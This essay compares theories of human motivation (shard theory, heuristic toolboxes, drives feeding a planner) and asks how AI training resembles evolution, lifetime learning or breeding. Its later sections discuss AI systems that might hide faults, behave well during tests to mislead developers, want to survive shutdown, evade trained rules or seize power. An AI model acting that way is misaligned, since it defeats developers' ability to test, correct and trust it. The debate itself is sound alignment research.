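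## Can one model cover both the misfiring drives and the persistent goals?

The Efe smokers who gave up a day for half a day's tobacco had a misfiring drive and a sound plan for satisfying it, and a model of motivation has to explain both. A model of people as bundles of heuristics can do so if we add heuristics for planning, and a model of people as goal-pursuers can if we add errors and weaknesses. In a third model, drives supply the goals and a planner pursues them. All three can describe almost any behaviour after the fact, so it matters how much we have to add to each and whether the additions lead to new predictions.

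### How a bundle could learn to plan

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, tries to explain how planning could grow out of a bundle of influences on decisions, which they call *shards*. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes human values as influences of this kind, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts.

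Their main example is a baby who drinks juice. At first she has no concept of juice. When sugar reaches her tongue, innate circuits produce a reward, and her brain strengthens whatever it was doing just beforehand. If she had grabbed a pouch in front of her, she becomes more likely to grab the next one she sees. If a pouch lies off to one side, she may learn to turn towards it first. Together these tendencies form a juice shard. This shard is still a heuristic, because she doesn't seek juice when she can't see a pouch.

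Meanwhile, her brain is learning to predict what she will see and hear next, whether or not she gets a reward. This gives her a model of the world in which the pouch behind her still exists. If remembering the pouch makes her turn round and drink, the reward reinforces the remembering as well as the actions. Eventually she can imagine several actions and their results, and the juice shard steers her towards those that end in juice. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. A shard for being near her parents bids for other plans, and she may end up asking her father for juice because both shards bid for that plan.

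Something like bidding occurs in simpler brains. In *The Hungry Brain* (2017), Stephan Guyenet describes how a lamprey, a jawless parasitic fish, decides what to do. Separate regions of its brain handle separate behaviours, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and each sends the striatum a signal that is stronger when the circumstances suit that behaviour. The striatum holds back every behaviour except the one with the strongest signal. The lamprey supports the theory's simpler claim, that parts of a brain bid for actions, but not its claim that shards like the child's bid for imagined outcomes.

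By the time the child asks for juice, she is pursuing an explicit goal. Her aims are still a bundle, in that each has its own history of rewards and is strongest in settings like those where it formed. In CHAI's example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts become a friendship shard.

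Pope and Turner use the idea to explain why a shopper who is trying to eat well might avoid the sweets aisle. Her desire for sweets is strongest when she can see them, and her other aims can lead her to plan around it in advance. The Philippine bank clients who locked their savings away may have done something similar.

Shard theory has more trouble explaining long projects, because a shard should fade when its context is gone. A defender can say that a mathematician gets small rewards from progress and from colleagues' respect, in the office, on walks and in the bath, until the wish to prove the theorem is active almost everywhere. This is plausible, but nobody recorded those rewards, and a similar story would fit a mathematician who gave up. Supporters have suggested testing the theory's assumptions instead, for example that the brain learns from reward. However, rival accounts share that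 assumption, so confirming it doesn't favour shard theory.

### Rules without motives

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer came to the idea of a bundle of heuristics through different reasoning. In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), he and his colleagues argue that people have an *adaptive toolbox*, a collection of quick rules that each suit a certain kind of problem. For example, a fielder running for a high ball can keep his eyes on it and adjust his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This brings him to where the ball will land without calculating its path.

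Another rule, take-the-best, helps people judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities is larger. It checks cues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that favours either option. Gigerenzer's group compared it with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the cues together, on 20 sets of real data. On the cases used to train both methods, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71 percent of the time and regression 68 percent, because regression had fitted some chance patterns in the training cases that did not recur.

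Heuristics do not always misfire in new environments. A simple rule can work better than a complicated calculation in a case nobody has met before, provided that the new case resembles the old ones in the right way.

But the toolbox explains how people pursue their goals better than it explains which goals they have. If a teammate shouts that he'll catch the ball, the fielder stops running, although the ball is still in the air and the rule still applies. The fielder was using the rule because he wanted someone on his side to catch the ball. The toolbox account also has to explain how people choose between tools. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto found in 2006 that people who received feedback gradually came to use whichever strategy worked better, so simple learning from reward may explain much of how people choose. The toolbox would then fit well with shard theory, but it would fit equally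 well with a planner.

### A planner with many ends

Defenders of explicit goals can start with people's persistent goals and explain lapses separately. On their account, a dieter who eats a biscuit wanted both to be thinner and to eat the biscuit. Someone who forgets to vote has a limited memory, and someone who pays too much for a car found the sums difficult. But defenders could explain any choice this way by adding another goal or another mistake. The account makes predictions only if people's goals are fairly stable, so that their choices are consistent with one another.

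*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman, 2014) tested whether they do. The researchers gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In every problem, people divided a budget between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out.

Suppose one problem allows up to €60 in account X, up to €30 in account Y, or a proportional mix, and another swaps the two limits. A woman picks €10 in X and €25 in Y in the first problem, and €25 in X and €10 in Y in the second. These choices contradict each other because each time she turned down the other combination, which would have used only three quarters of her budget (in the first problem, 25/60 + 10/30 = 0.75).

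The researchers scored people by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. The woman would score 0.75, and someone who never contradicted herself would score 1. The average was about 0.88. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even after allowing for income, education and other differences, so the score seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment.

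The consistency score doesn't measure planning, though. Someone who always puts the same amount in each account scores a perfect 1, and so does someone who always puts everything in the account with the better rate. Either could be following a rule without thinking about the money. A careful planner who sometimes drags the pointer too far will score below 1. We would expect high consistency if people had stable goals, but it can't show that those goals guide their choices.

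Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a kind of inconsistency that is harder to blame on slips. In 1971 they offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

Students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. In one pair, the safe bet was worth $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Random errors should have produced reversals in both directions, but students who chose the long shot much less often put a higher price on the safe bet.

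The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, whereas choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already had. If so, the planner's goals are less stable than the account requires.

A defender can reply that the two bets differ by a cent, so a student who wanted money lost almost nothing by being inconsistent. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded bets with people so that each person lost money every time they reversed their preference, and most soon stopped reversing. This suggests that people had a fairly stable wish for money but formed their preferences between bets on the spot, and revised them when those preferences lost them money. People could also have learned to stop reversing from the losses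 alone, without working out why they were losing.

The explicit-goal account doesn't explain why people have these ends and not others. Its list of what people want includes sweetness, sex and children, but that list comes from observing people.

### Drives that supply the ends

The mixed account is meant to explain the list. In *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, the researcher Steven Byrnes describes the human brain as a model-based learner with innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He thinks these drives are centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain, and that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the drives. *Two subsystems* calls these regions the Steering Subsystem and contrasts them with a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex.

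Byrnes illustrates the division of labour with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Someone tries a slice, and her drives mark the experience as good. Her learning system connects this with its idea of the cake. Much later, the thought of ordering one appeals to her because she expects to get the cake. The drives contain no information about bakeries or telephones and don't need any, because the planner works out how to get the cake.

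This also explains how a few innate drives could lead to many desires. Byrnes points out that he likes a certain brand of chocolate, a certain river, his neighbour Dani and perhaps five thousand other things, and nobody thinks he has a gene for each. Genes affect what sugar tastes like and perhaps which landscapes look attractive, and he learned to like these particular things through experience.

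An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) supports this picture. Each time a lever slid into a rat's cage, the rat got a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea in its mouth. The rats soon shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that mimicked a dangerous shortage of salt, which these rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state.

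Nothing good had ever followed that lever, so the rats could not have been repeating a rewarded action. They seem to have remembered what the lever predicted and given it a new value. In Byrnes's explanation, the learning system predicts a salty taste and passes the prediction to the older circuits, which now treat salt as good. Shard theory can explain this only if innate circuits can change the value of a learned cue without any new reward, which brings it close to Byrnes's model. However, the experiment doesn't show planning, because walking up to a lever doesn't require any.

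The mixed account must also explain when a drive works through the planner and when it bypasses the planner. People flinch from a wasp without planning to, but they use the planner when they decide to move the picnic indoors. The popcorn and two-step experiments suggest that learned habits sometimes bypass the planner too, though much of that evidence is disputed. Including three routes to behaviour lets a model explain more than it could with one, but also makes it harder to disprove.

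### From breathing to curiosity

Drives also differ in how much they leave to the planner. In an online debate about what evolution selected for, one participant proposed a spectrum with breathing and blinking at one end. It is hard to say whether a person has a goal of breathing or just a clock that makes her breathe, as a cup's shape makes it hold water. At the other end are curiosity, concern for others and the fear of death, which hardly specify any behaviour. Curiosity has led people to taste unfamiliar plants, read books, do abstract mathematics and launch rockets.

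The eradication of smallpox fits well at the open end. For almost all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people did so within two centuries of the first vaccine. They had probably always feared disease and grieved for those who died of it, and new knowledge probably let them act on these old motives in a new way. An observer who saw only behaviour might think instead that a new drive had appeared. A Babylonian who heard of a magic that could end a disease forever would understand why people wanted it, although he might wonder why they shared it with foreigners.

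The spectrum predicts that the less a drive specifies its means, the more people's behaviour will change when they learn new facts. Neither pure model predicts this by itself. Explorers change their plans when they learn of a cheaper route to the Moon, but learning about carbon dioxide barely changes how people breathe. Sexual desire and hunger should fall in between, since they are fairly specific about what satisfies them but leave people to work out how to get it.

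The open end includes strong urges as well as calm reflection. Curiosity can lead almost anywhere, yet it can motivate people much as an appetite does. Johnny Lau and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of food or videos of magic tricks, then let them risk an electric shock for a chance to win the food or learn the secret behind the trick. People accepted more risk when they were more curious, much as they did when they wanted the food more.

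Behaviour at the ends of the spectrum is also mixed. Free divers learn to hold their breath for minutes because they want a record, so a planner has some control even over breathing. But that control is limited, and a diver who stays down too long will surface or black out, whatever she has planned.

### Do genes or other people choose our values?

Shard theory and Byrnes's model both rely heavily on learning. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random and that only crude reward circuits are innate. Miller replies that values are heritable. He cites a 2015 review covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability across all traits was 0.49 and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Political values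 have a heritability of about 0.4, and food preferences, religiosity and moral attitudes are heritable too.

Miller also points to estimates that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. He would expect heritability to fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards at birth and experience determined everything afterwards.

But we can learn little from heritability about how genes have their effect. People may inherit differences in how rewarding they find novelty or obedience, and these could lead them to different political parties even though nobody carries a gene for a party. One of shard theory's developers guesses that genes account for roughly half of the differences between people's values, and sees no conflict with the theory. Byrnes argues that learning can even explain why heritability rises with age. A sheltered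 child who is disposed to like authoritarian ideas may never hear any, but by forty she will have met many ideas and kept those that appealed to her. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they can't show how much that culture contributes to values that everyone in it shares.

A second dispute is about how specific innate motives can be. Pope and Turner argue that genes can't attach fear directly to the idea of death, because each person learns that idea and stores it in different neurons, and young children don't have it at all. Miller objects that genes build spines and inner ears without having to find anything in advance, and selection keeps the versions that work. The analogy fails because a spine doesn't have to connect with an idea that a person learns at age five. But Miller is probably right that not everything innate is "crude". If the research on siblings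 is correct, people respond to the sight of their own mother caring for a newborn, which is a fairly specific cue.

The larger omission is the influence of other people. A girl who wants to be a doctor has probably never been rewarded for practising medicine. She has seen a doctor whom others respect, or heard her parents talk about one. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) gives imitation a separate role from learning through reward. When a society's structure changes, reward pushes people towards new values, while imitation holds them to the old ones and keeps the change from being too abrupt. A shard theorist can say that approval is itself a reward. That explains the case of a girl whose parents praise her ambition, but it is less convincing for a girl who copies her aunt and has never told her about the ambition.

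The essay *social agency* denies that human planning develops the way shard theory describes, with reflexes generalising into heuristics and heuristics into a general planner. It attributes a view similar to shard theory's to Byrnes. The two-step experiments suggest that people plan well mainly when someone has explained the situation to them. If so, a child may get much of her ability to plan from conversation and little from learning to reach for juice.

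### Does reflection unify a bundle?

If people begin with many separate motives, thinking about those motives might make them more unified. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* names this process and defines it as learning to represent one's earlier values as examples of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with the same mixed moral feelings as everyone else, about promises, fairness and cruelty, but come to care mainly about total welfare and try to derive the rest from it. In a milder case, someone who dislikes litter, whaling and felled trees comes to think of herself as an environmentalist.

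Ngo thinks people's desire for simple values competes with their desire to keep the values they have, which he calls conservatism. A utilitarian accepts many conclusions that others find repugnant because she cares far more about simplicity. People systematise morality more than anything else, and rarely feel a need to find a principle behind their taste in food.

Goals can also become more specific. Someone who wanted to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause, and someone who valued friendship may come to value three particular friends. Ngo calls this concretisation. Reflection and experience therefore don't always lead to fewer and broader goals.

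A person can also adopt a principle without changing their behaviour much. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) asked American professors about eating the meat of mammals. Sixty percent of ethicists rated it as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the non-philosophers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

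Another study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2020) found more encouraging evidence that reflection can change behaviour. They assigned 1,143 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, and collected campus restaurant receipts from some of them. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 percent to 45 among the students who discussed meat, and stayed at 52 percent among the others. An argument can therefore change what people eat, even though evolved appetites for food are strong, but the effect was modest. Some students had also watched a video on the subject, which may have affected their feelings more than their principles.

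Pope thinks that social pressure partly determines which motives people keep when they reflect on them. He told the podcast AXRP that people encourage one another to have certain preferences, and that these become the ones they endorse in themselves. He imagines a pill that would switch which of two programming languages someone is better at. Most people would accept that change, but they wouldn't take a pill that made them a worse person. If he is right, people don't give equal weight to every motive in the bundle when they reflect. For example, the urge to save effort influences most of what people do, yet few would list it among their values.

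Human motivation may also not divide neatly into items that one model could unify. tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that a human value isn't a single piece of brain, concept or plan. Someone who meets an old friend after many years may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, without the two of them resuming the things they used to do together. The friendship had also consisted of habits, shared jokes and expectations, which the feeling alone can't easily rebuild. A person who decides that friendship is one of her highest values has named this whole collection, but she may still not act on it, for example by forgetting to call her friends.

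### Can a test still tell them apart?

The bundle and planner models become hard to distinguish once a bundle can plan and a planner can have many goals and a poor memory. Under either model, a woman can want sweets, health and her friends' company, and can avoid the sweets aisle. Their predictions still differ when a cue changes but carries no information about the outcome. In a bundle, the cue strengthens one motive and so changes the plan, whereas a planner should ignore it.

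Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) came close to such a test. They asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some chose when they were hungry and others just after eating, and the snack would arrive at a time of day when they would probably be either hungry or full. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

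| | Full when the snack arrives | Hungry when the snack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Full when choosing | 26% | 56% |
| Hungry when choosing | 42% | 78% |

Expected hunger raised the figure by 30 to 36 percentage points, so people were planning for how they would feel. But being hungry when they chose raised it by another 16 to 22 points, even though that hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived. A drive seems to have affected a plan for a day when it would serve no purpose.

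A defender of the planner model can say that hungry people find it hard to imagine being full, so they plan sensibly from a false prediction. Researchers could check this by asking people beforehand how hungry they expect to be, reminding them of the answer, and seeing whether their present hunger still affects what they choose. If it does, a mistaken prediction isn't the explanation. If it doesn't, people do have a planner, but their appetites can distort its predictions.

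The same method could measure how far any motive depends on its cues. A man deciding whether to take a job abroad might give more weight to a friendship if the friend's photograph is on his desk, even though the photograph tells him nothing new. If it changes his decision, a shard theorist will say that it activated a motive, and a defender of the planner will say that it reminded him of a goal he had overlooked. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask him to list everything that matters to him about the move, so that he has already remembered the friend, and then show him the photograph.

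## How closely does AI training resemble evolution or a human lifetime?

Human motives come from natural selection over many generations and from learning within a single lifetime. An AI system's motives, if it has any, come from training. What we can learn about AI from the human findings depends on how closely training resembles those two processes.

Most current AI systems are *neural networks*, very large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To make a *language model*, developers start with random parameters, show the network a passage of text, and compare its prediction of what comes next with the actual text. *Gradient descent* then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have improved the prediction, and moves them all a little in the better direction. After a vast number of these steps, the network predicts text very well.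 Developers usually train it further by scoring its answers, or its attempts at tasks, and adjusting the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers call this score a reward, but the word doesn't imply the system enjoys getting it.

### Three comparisons

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, with gradient descent in the role of natural selection and parameters in the role of genes. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both processes blindly adjust a system's internals until it behaves as required. Selection favoured people who had children, and produced people who want sex, sweetness and company. Training for helpful answers might likewise produce a system that wants something that happened to accompany helpful answers during training. If this comparison is right, the most relevant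 human evidence is about contraception, sweeteners and drugs, because it shows how people act on their drives when they gain options their ancestors lacked.

Pope, who helped to develop shard theory, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that learning within a lifetime is a much better comparison for AI training than evolution is, because experience changes the connections in a brain much as examples change the parameters of a network. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) take the same view in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that we can predict fairly reliably that someone who grows up in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will think so too. On this comparison, the relevant evidence is about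 habits, acquired tastes and the ambitions that children pick up from adults. That evidence is encouraging in some ways, since people often come to value what others teach them, but it also includes the cinema-goers who kept eating stale popcorn out of habit.

Another comparison is selective breeding. A dog breeder, like an AI developer, chooses both the behaviour to select for and the environment. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and many of the exceptions were bred for aggression. So the result looks quite good if we judge it by whether dogs turned out as their breeders intended, rather than by whether they maximise their fitness. Nobody has bred people in this way, so little of the human evidence bears on this comparison. The comparison also suggests that a dog that became far cleverer than its owner might still love having an owner, but replace the one it had with something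 better.

| | Evolution | A lifetime | Selective breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What corresponds to gradient descent | Natural selection | Learning in the brain | The breeder's choice of parents |
| What corresponds to the parameters | Genes | Connections between brain cells | Genes |
| What corresponds to the developers' score | Reproductive success | Inherited reward circuits | The breeder's preferences |
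| Most relevant evidence | Contraception, sweeteners, drugs | Habits, acquired tastes, taught values | Dogs and other domestic animals |

In people, evolution also shapes the brain that does the learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint from the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, describes a simulation of this in which each network learned briefly during its "life" and selection favoured the starting parameters of those that performed best afterwards. After 4,000 generations, the networks still did badly after such brief training, but they learned the task quickly when trained for longer, so selection had apparently made them better learners without giving them much of the skill itself.

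The journal's reviewers doubted how well the simulation represents evolution. Each simulated parent passed on its full set of starting parameters, far more detail than a genome could carry. One reviewer also asked for a comparison without selection, to see how much of the effect selection had caused. Even so, the simulation has a structure that ordinary AI training lacks. Developers normally train one large network directly instead of breeding thousands of generations of learners.

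### A brain built from 750 megabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four types and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Natural selection has to shape an entire brain through this small store of information. It could add only a handful of bits each generation, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate correction for each of a network's billions or trillions of parameters every time the network processes a batch of text.

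Barnett and colleagues think that evolution's indirect influence on motivation weakens the comparison with AI training. A genome contains nothing that a person learns during life, so selection can influence what someone will want only by setting up the learning in advance, which naturally makes the results hard to predict. Gradient descent acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour, so they expect a much closer relationship between what developers train for and what they get. Pope similarly argues that a process which can use a system's internal workings controls it better than one that uses only the results, even if the person running the process doesn't know how the system works.

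Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but don't find it reassuring. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way for a few genes to do this was to make people who really cared about their friends. Genes also couldn't encode every situation in which lying is safe, and people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work this out, so some ended up valuing honesty for its own sake. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of conversational patterns, so it can make a model talk like a friend without making it care about anyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with the example of a person who can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

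Both arguments seem partly right. Adjusting every parameter gives developers close control over how a system behaves on its training examples. But several different motives could produce the same behaviour on those examples, and greater precision doesn't by itself determine which one the system acquires. It may even remove a pressure towards simple motives that happened to help in humans.

The extra room for detail also bears on whether a trained system is a heuristic bundle. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 126 layers that each perform about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 consecutive steps to produce each small piece of text. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, in what they call a wild guess, that it makes up for this limited depth by storing an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns, which overlap and work together, along with some deeper structures.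 This sounds a lot like a heuristic bundle. But models can take many more steps by writing out their reasoning and then reading it, and newer ones do this much more. By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares already found the latest models less shallow.

They place the 2024 models above the *Sphex* wasp and perhaps near the beaver, whose planning they rate quite highly, but they advise against general comparisons between AI and animals. They say that someone in early 2023 might have claimed that language models were really at the level of an insect, and only seemed cleverer because they specialised in English as bees specialise in hives. They think even this would have been a stretch, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. They recommend using only specific, narrow analogies, and using them carefully. That seems sensible, and it also limits how much their own comparison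 between human drives and AI motives can prove.

### Does a fixed objective help?

Natural selection favoured different traits as conditions changed, whereas a developer can score an AI system the same way throughout a training run. This should remove one cause of misfiring drives, since the system won't acquire a motive that was useful early in training and harmful later.

However, the score is usually a proxy for what the developer wants. Developers train language models to predict text because text is plentiful and the predictions are easy to check, though hardly anyone wants the predictions for their own sake. Later they may reward answers that users like, and a user with a delusion may like an answer that agrees with it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, connects this problem with Goodhart's law, a principle from social science that once people treat a measure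 as their goal, it becomes a less reliable measure of what they originally cared about. For example, teachers may prepare pupils for a test at the expense of understanding. Some staff in the smallpox programme vaccinated the same schoolchildren again and again, even though the programme had a clear and constant aim.

Heylighen is more optimistic about what AI systems will want. He traces the drives of living things to their need to keep feeding and repairing themselves to stay alive. A language model has no such need and produces text for other people's purposes. He concludes that it has no drive to preserve itself or dominate anyone, though it absorbs human values from its training text.

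This is a good reason not to expect an AI system to have hunger or a fear of heights. It is a weaker reason to expect no interest in survival, because a planner can want to survive without a drive to do so. A woman who hopes to finish a book has a reason to stay alive even if death doesn't frighten her. Heylighen doubts that AI systems will reason this way, because no possible computer could work out the best action in an open-ended world. But a system doesn't need to find the best action to notice that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Human writing is also full of people who want to live, so a model that learns other human values from it could learn that one too.

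### Can developers correct what selection could not?

Natural selection could not test in advance how our ancestors would behave in new environments. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observes that anyone able to test our ancestors could easily have shown that they didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake, for example by offering them sex without pregnancy and watching what they did. AI developers can run tests like this before they release a system, and retrain it if they dislike the result.

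Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer the way cars and planes did, as people use each version and fix its faults in the next. They say that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept fixing problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while a system is too weak to resist. Once an AI could kill everyone, methods that its makers had tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time.

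Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between before and after is so sharp. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who raise dragons as slaves, in which the dragons will turn on their owners once they are strong enough, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons would behave.

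Slow progress gives developers more chances to notice a fault, but only if the fault appears in weaker systems and those systems don't hide it. Our ancestors would have been easy to test partly because they had no reason to deceive the tester. An AI might have a reason if it knows its developers will retrain it when they dislike its motives. A child whose parents punish lying may learn to be honest or to lie more convincingly, and the parents can't always tell which.

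### Knowing what the goal is

Until recently nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not have made people desire it. Carlsmith argues that language models differ because learning to predict human text gives them some grasp of helpfulness and honesty before developers begin to reward them for being helpful and honest. This makes these concepts more likely, though not certain, to become part of what motivates the models.

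A system can understand a goal without caring about it. Most people who understand inclusive fitness, for example, have no wish to maximise it. But they learned about it after their drives were in place, and nobody rewarded them for pursuing it. A language model learns about a goal before it is rewarded for pursuing it, so it may resemble a child who knows what honesty means before her parents praise her for it.

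Even then, we don't know what the praise teaches her. She may come to value honesty, her parents' approval, or not getting caught, any of which would produce the same behaviour while her parents are watching. Having the concept early makes the intended motive available without removing the others. Still, that availability seems to be the most important difference between training and evolution, because the goal that selection might have given us wasn't available.

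### Ice cream and two training runs

Pope thinks that the standard example of a misfiring drive, modern people's taste for ice cream, shows reward working normally. A person tries ice cream, the taste triggers her reward circuits, and she becomes more likely to eat it again. Anyone who knew what had rewarded her could have predicted the result.

AI researchers worry about a different kind of failure, in which a system behaves well during training and badly somewhere new. The ice cream example involves two people, one who grew up without ice cream and learned to like other foods, and one who grew up with it and learned to like it. Neither moves from one setting to another. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes ancestral and modern people as different "training runs". For an AI to acquire a bad motive in the same way, it would have to do something bad during training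 and be rewarded for it.

Pope is largely right about ice cream, which is familiar to the person eating it even though it is new to the species. His point applies less well to the reward circuits, which selection shaped before ice cream existed. The gull chicks that pecked at a striped rod had never been fed from one, so learning doesn't explain their preference. Learned tastes can also cause mistakes in new settings. One of Pope's critics imagines a person who likes licking cold things and, on a freezing day, licks a metal pole.

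His critics also point out that a system which learns exactly what its developers reward can still be dangerous. Developers may choose a reward because it is simple to calculate, and then get a system that pursues that reward instead of what they wanted. If Pope is right, the ice cream example is better evidence of the danger of rewarding the wrong thing than of how a well-trained system might change in a new environment.

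### Is evolution any evidence at all?

Pope also makes a wider argument about the *sharp left turn*, a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become far more capable and the methods that kept them well behaved stop working. People who expect this often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short stretch of evolutionary time.

Pope attributes that growth to a peculiarity of evolution. He assumes that a brain updates itself at least twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while the genes of the species change only once. Before culture, death wiped out nearly everything an animal had learned. Once people could teach one another, passing on even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned was enough to make culture advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't throw away a billion steps of learning for every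 step they keep, so they can't get a comparable speedup by keeping more. Pope compares people who draw lessons from evolution to carmakers who fear explosions because a rival's cars blew up, when the rival had used landmines as hubcaps.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because the mechanisms nearly always differ in some way. He also argued that if civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, most of us would have found that reassuring about AI. The opposite happened, so he thinks we should be at least a little worried. He doesn't find Pope's account very comforting either, because if people's motives depend on the details of how they learned, then new AI systems, which learn from new data by new methods, may turn out differently from old ones.

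Pope answered that Mowshowitz's imagined history is close to impossible. He thinks that, given how evolution works, people would have turned out much as they did whether or not AI training has the same problem. If the human result was almost certain either way, it justifies very little worry, though Mowshowitz is right that it must justify some if the opposite result would have been reassuring.

### How doubt weakens the evidence

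A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the analogy. Suppose that before looking at the human evidence, someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a trained AI is a heuristic bundle. If the analogy holds, similar causes shape people and AI, so the human findings are more probable if a trained AI is a bundle (say 0.8) than if it isn't (say 0.2). If the analogy fails, the findings have nothing to do with AI, and their probability is 0.5 either way.

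Someone who is certain of the analogy should raise the estimate from 50 to 80 percent. Someone who is only 30 percent confident in it has to average the two cases:

if trained AI is a bundle: (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.59

if it is not: (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.41

The two possibilities started out equally likely, so the new estimate is 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41), or 59 percent. Someone who gives the analogy no weight, as Pope nearly does for evolution, stays at 50 percent. Doubt about the analogy therefore moves the estimate back towards 50 percent, but it isn't evidence that a trained AI is a planner or that it is safe.

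The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are also generous, because the human evidence is mixed. People crave tobacco against their own interests, but they also plan an eleven-hour trip to get it. With 0.6 and 0.4 instead, certainty about the analogy would raise the estimate only to 60 percent, and 30 percent confidence in the analogy would raise it to 53 percent. A person could reasonably use different confidence levels for different findings, such as a low one for contraception and a higher one for the experiments on habits.

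### Could strange motives still be safe?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a messy mix of strange drives. They argue that a *superintelligent* system, one far more capable than any human, would use its power to create the world it most wanted, and that this world would be worthless to us. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he responded, thinks such drives are quite plausible but doubts that they make disaster inevitable.

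He agrees that an AI which remade the whole future to suit its own values would need values almost exactly like ours. But he doesn't think developers should build such a system. He wants one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. Such behaviour depends mainly on the system's motives about its own actions, like an honest person's reluctance to lie, and less on how it wants the world to be. These motives need to produce acceptable behaviour only in the dangerous situations the system actually meets.

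Carlsmith compares this with programs that recognise cats in photographs. Slight alterations that wouldn't fool a person can fool these programs, so they evidently don't see cats as we do, but they still recognise most cats in new pictures. He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases, and we can still trust both of them in most new situations.

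A slightly wrong idea of a cat matters more when creating the most catlike image possible than when sorting ordinary photographs. The search for the most catlike image may lead straight to the cases where the idea is wrong, while ordinary photographs rarely include them. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like sorting, because an AI system only has to recognise certain actions and reject them. If it makes a mistake, the result may be strange behaviour rather than a catastrophe.

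The sexual aversion between children who grow up together is a human example of a motive like this. It doesn't depend on ancestry, but it probably prevented a lot of incest. When it misfires, as in the Taiwanese marriages, it doesn't make anyone pursue a dangerous new aim. A heuristic can therefore be reliable enough without representing its purpose, although nobody in those families was searching for a way around the aversion.

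An AI with an ambitious goal might search for ways around the rules it was trained to follow. Carlsmith says that if developers train it not to lie, it may find an equally harmful plan that involves no lies. A weak aversion to lying might fail when the stakes are high, but an absolute one could make the system so cautious about making false statements that it became useless. The system might also behave well during tests to mislead its developers.

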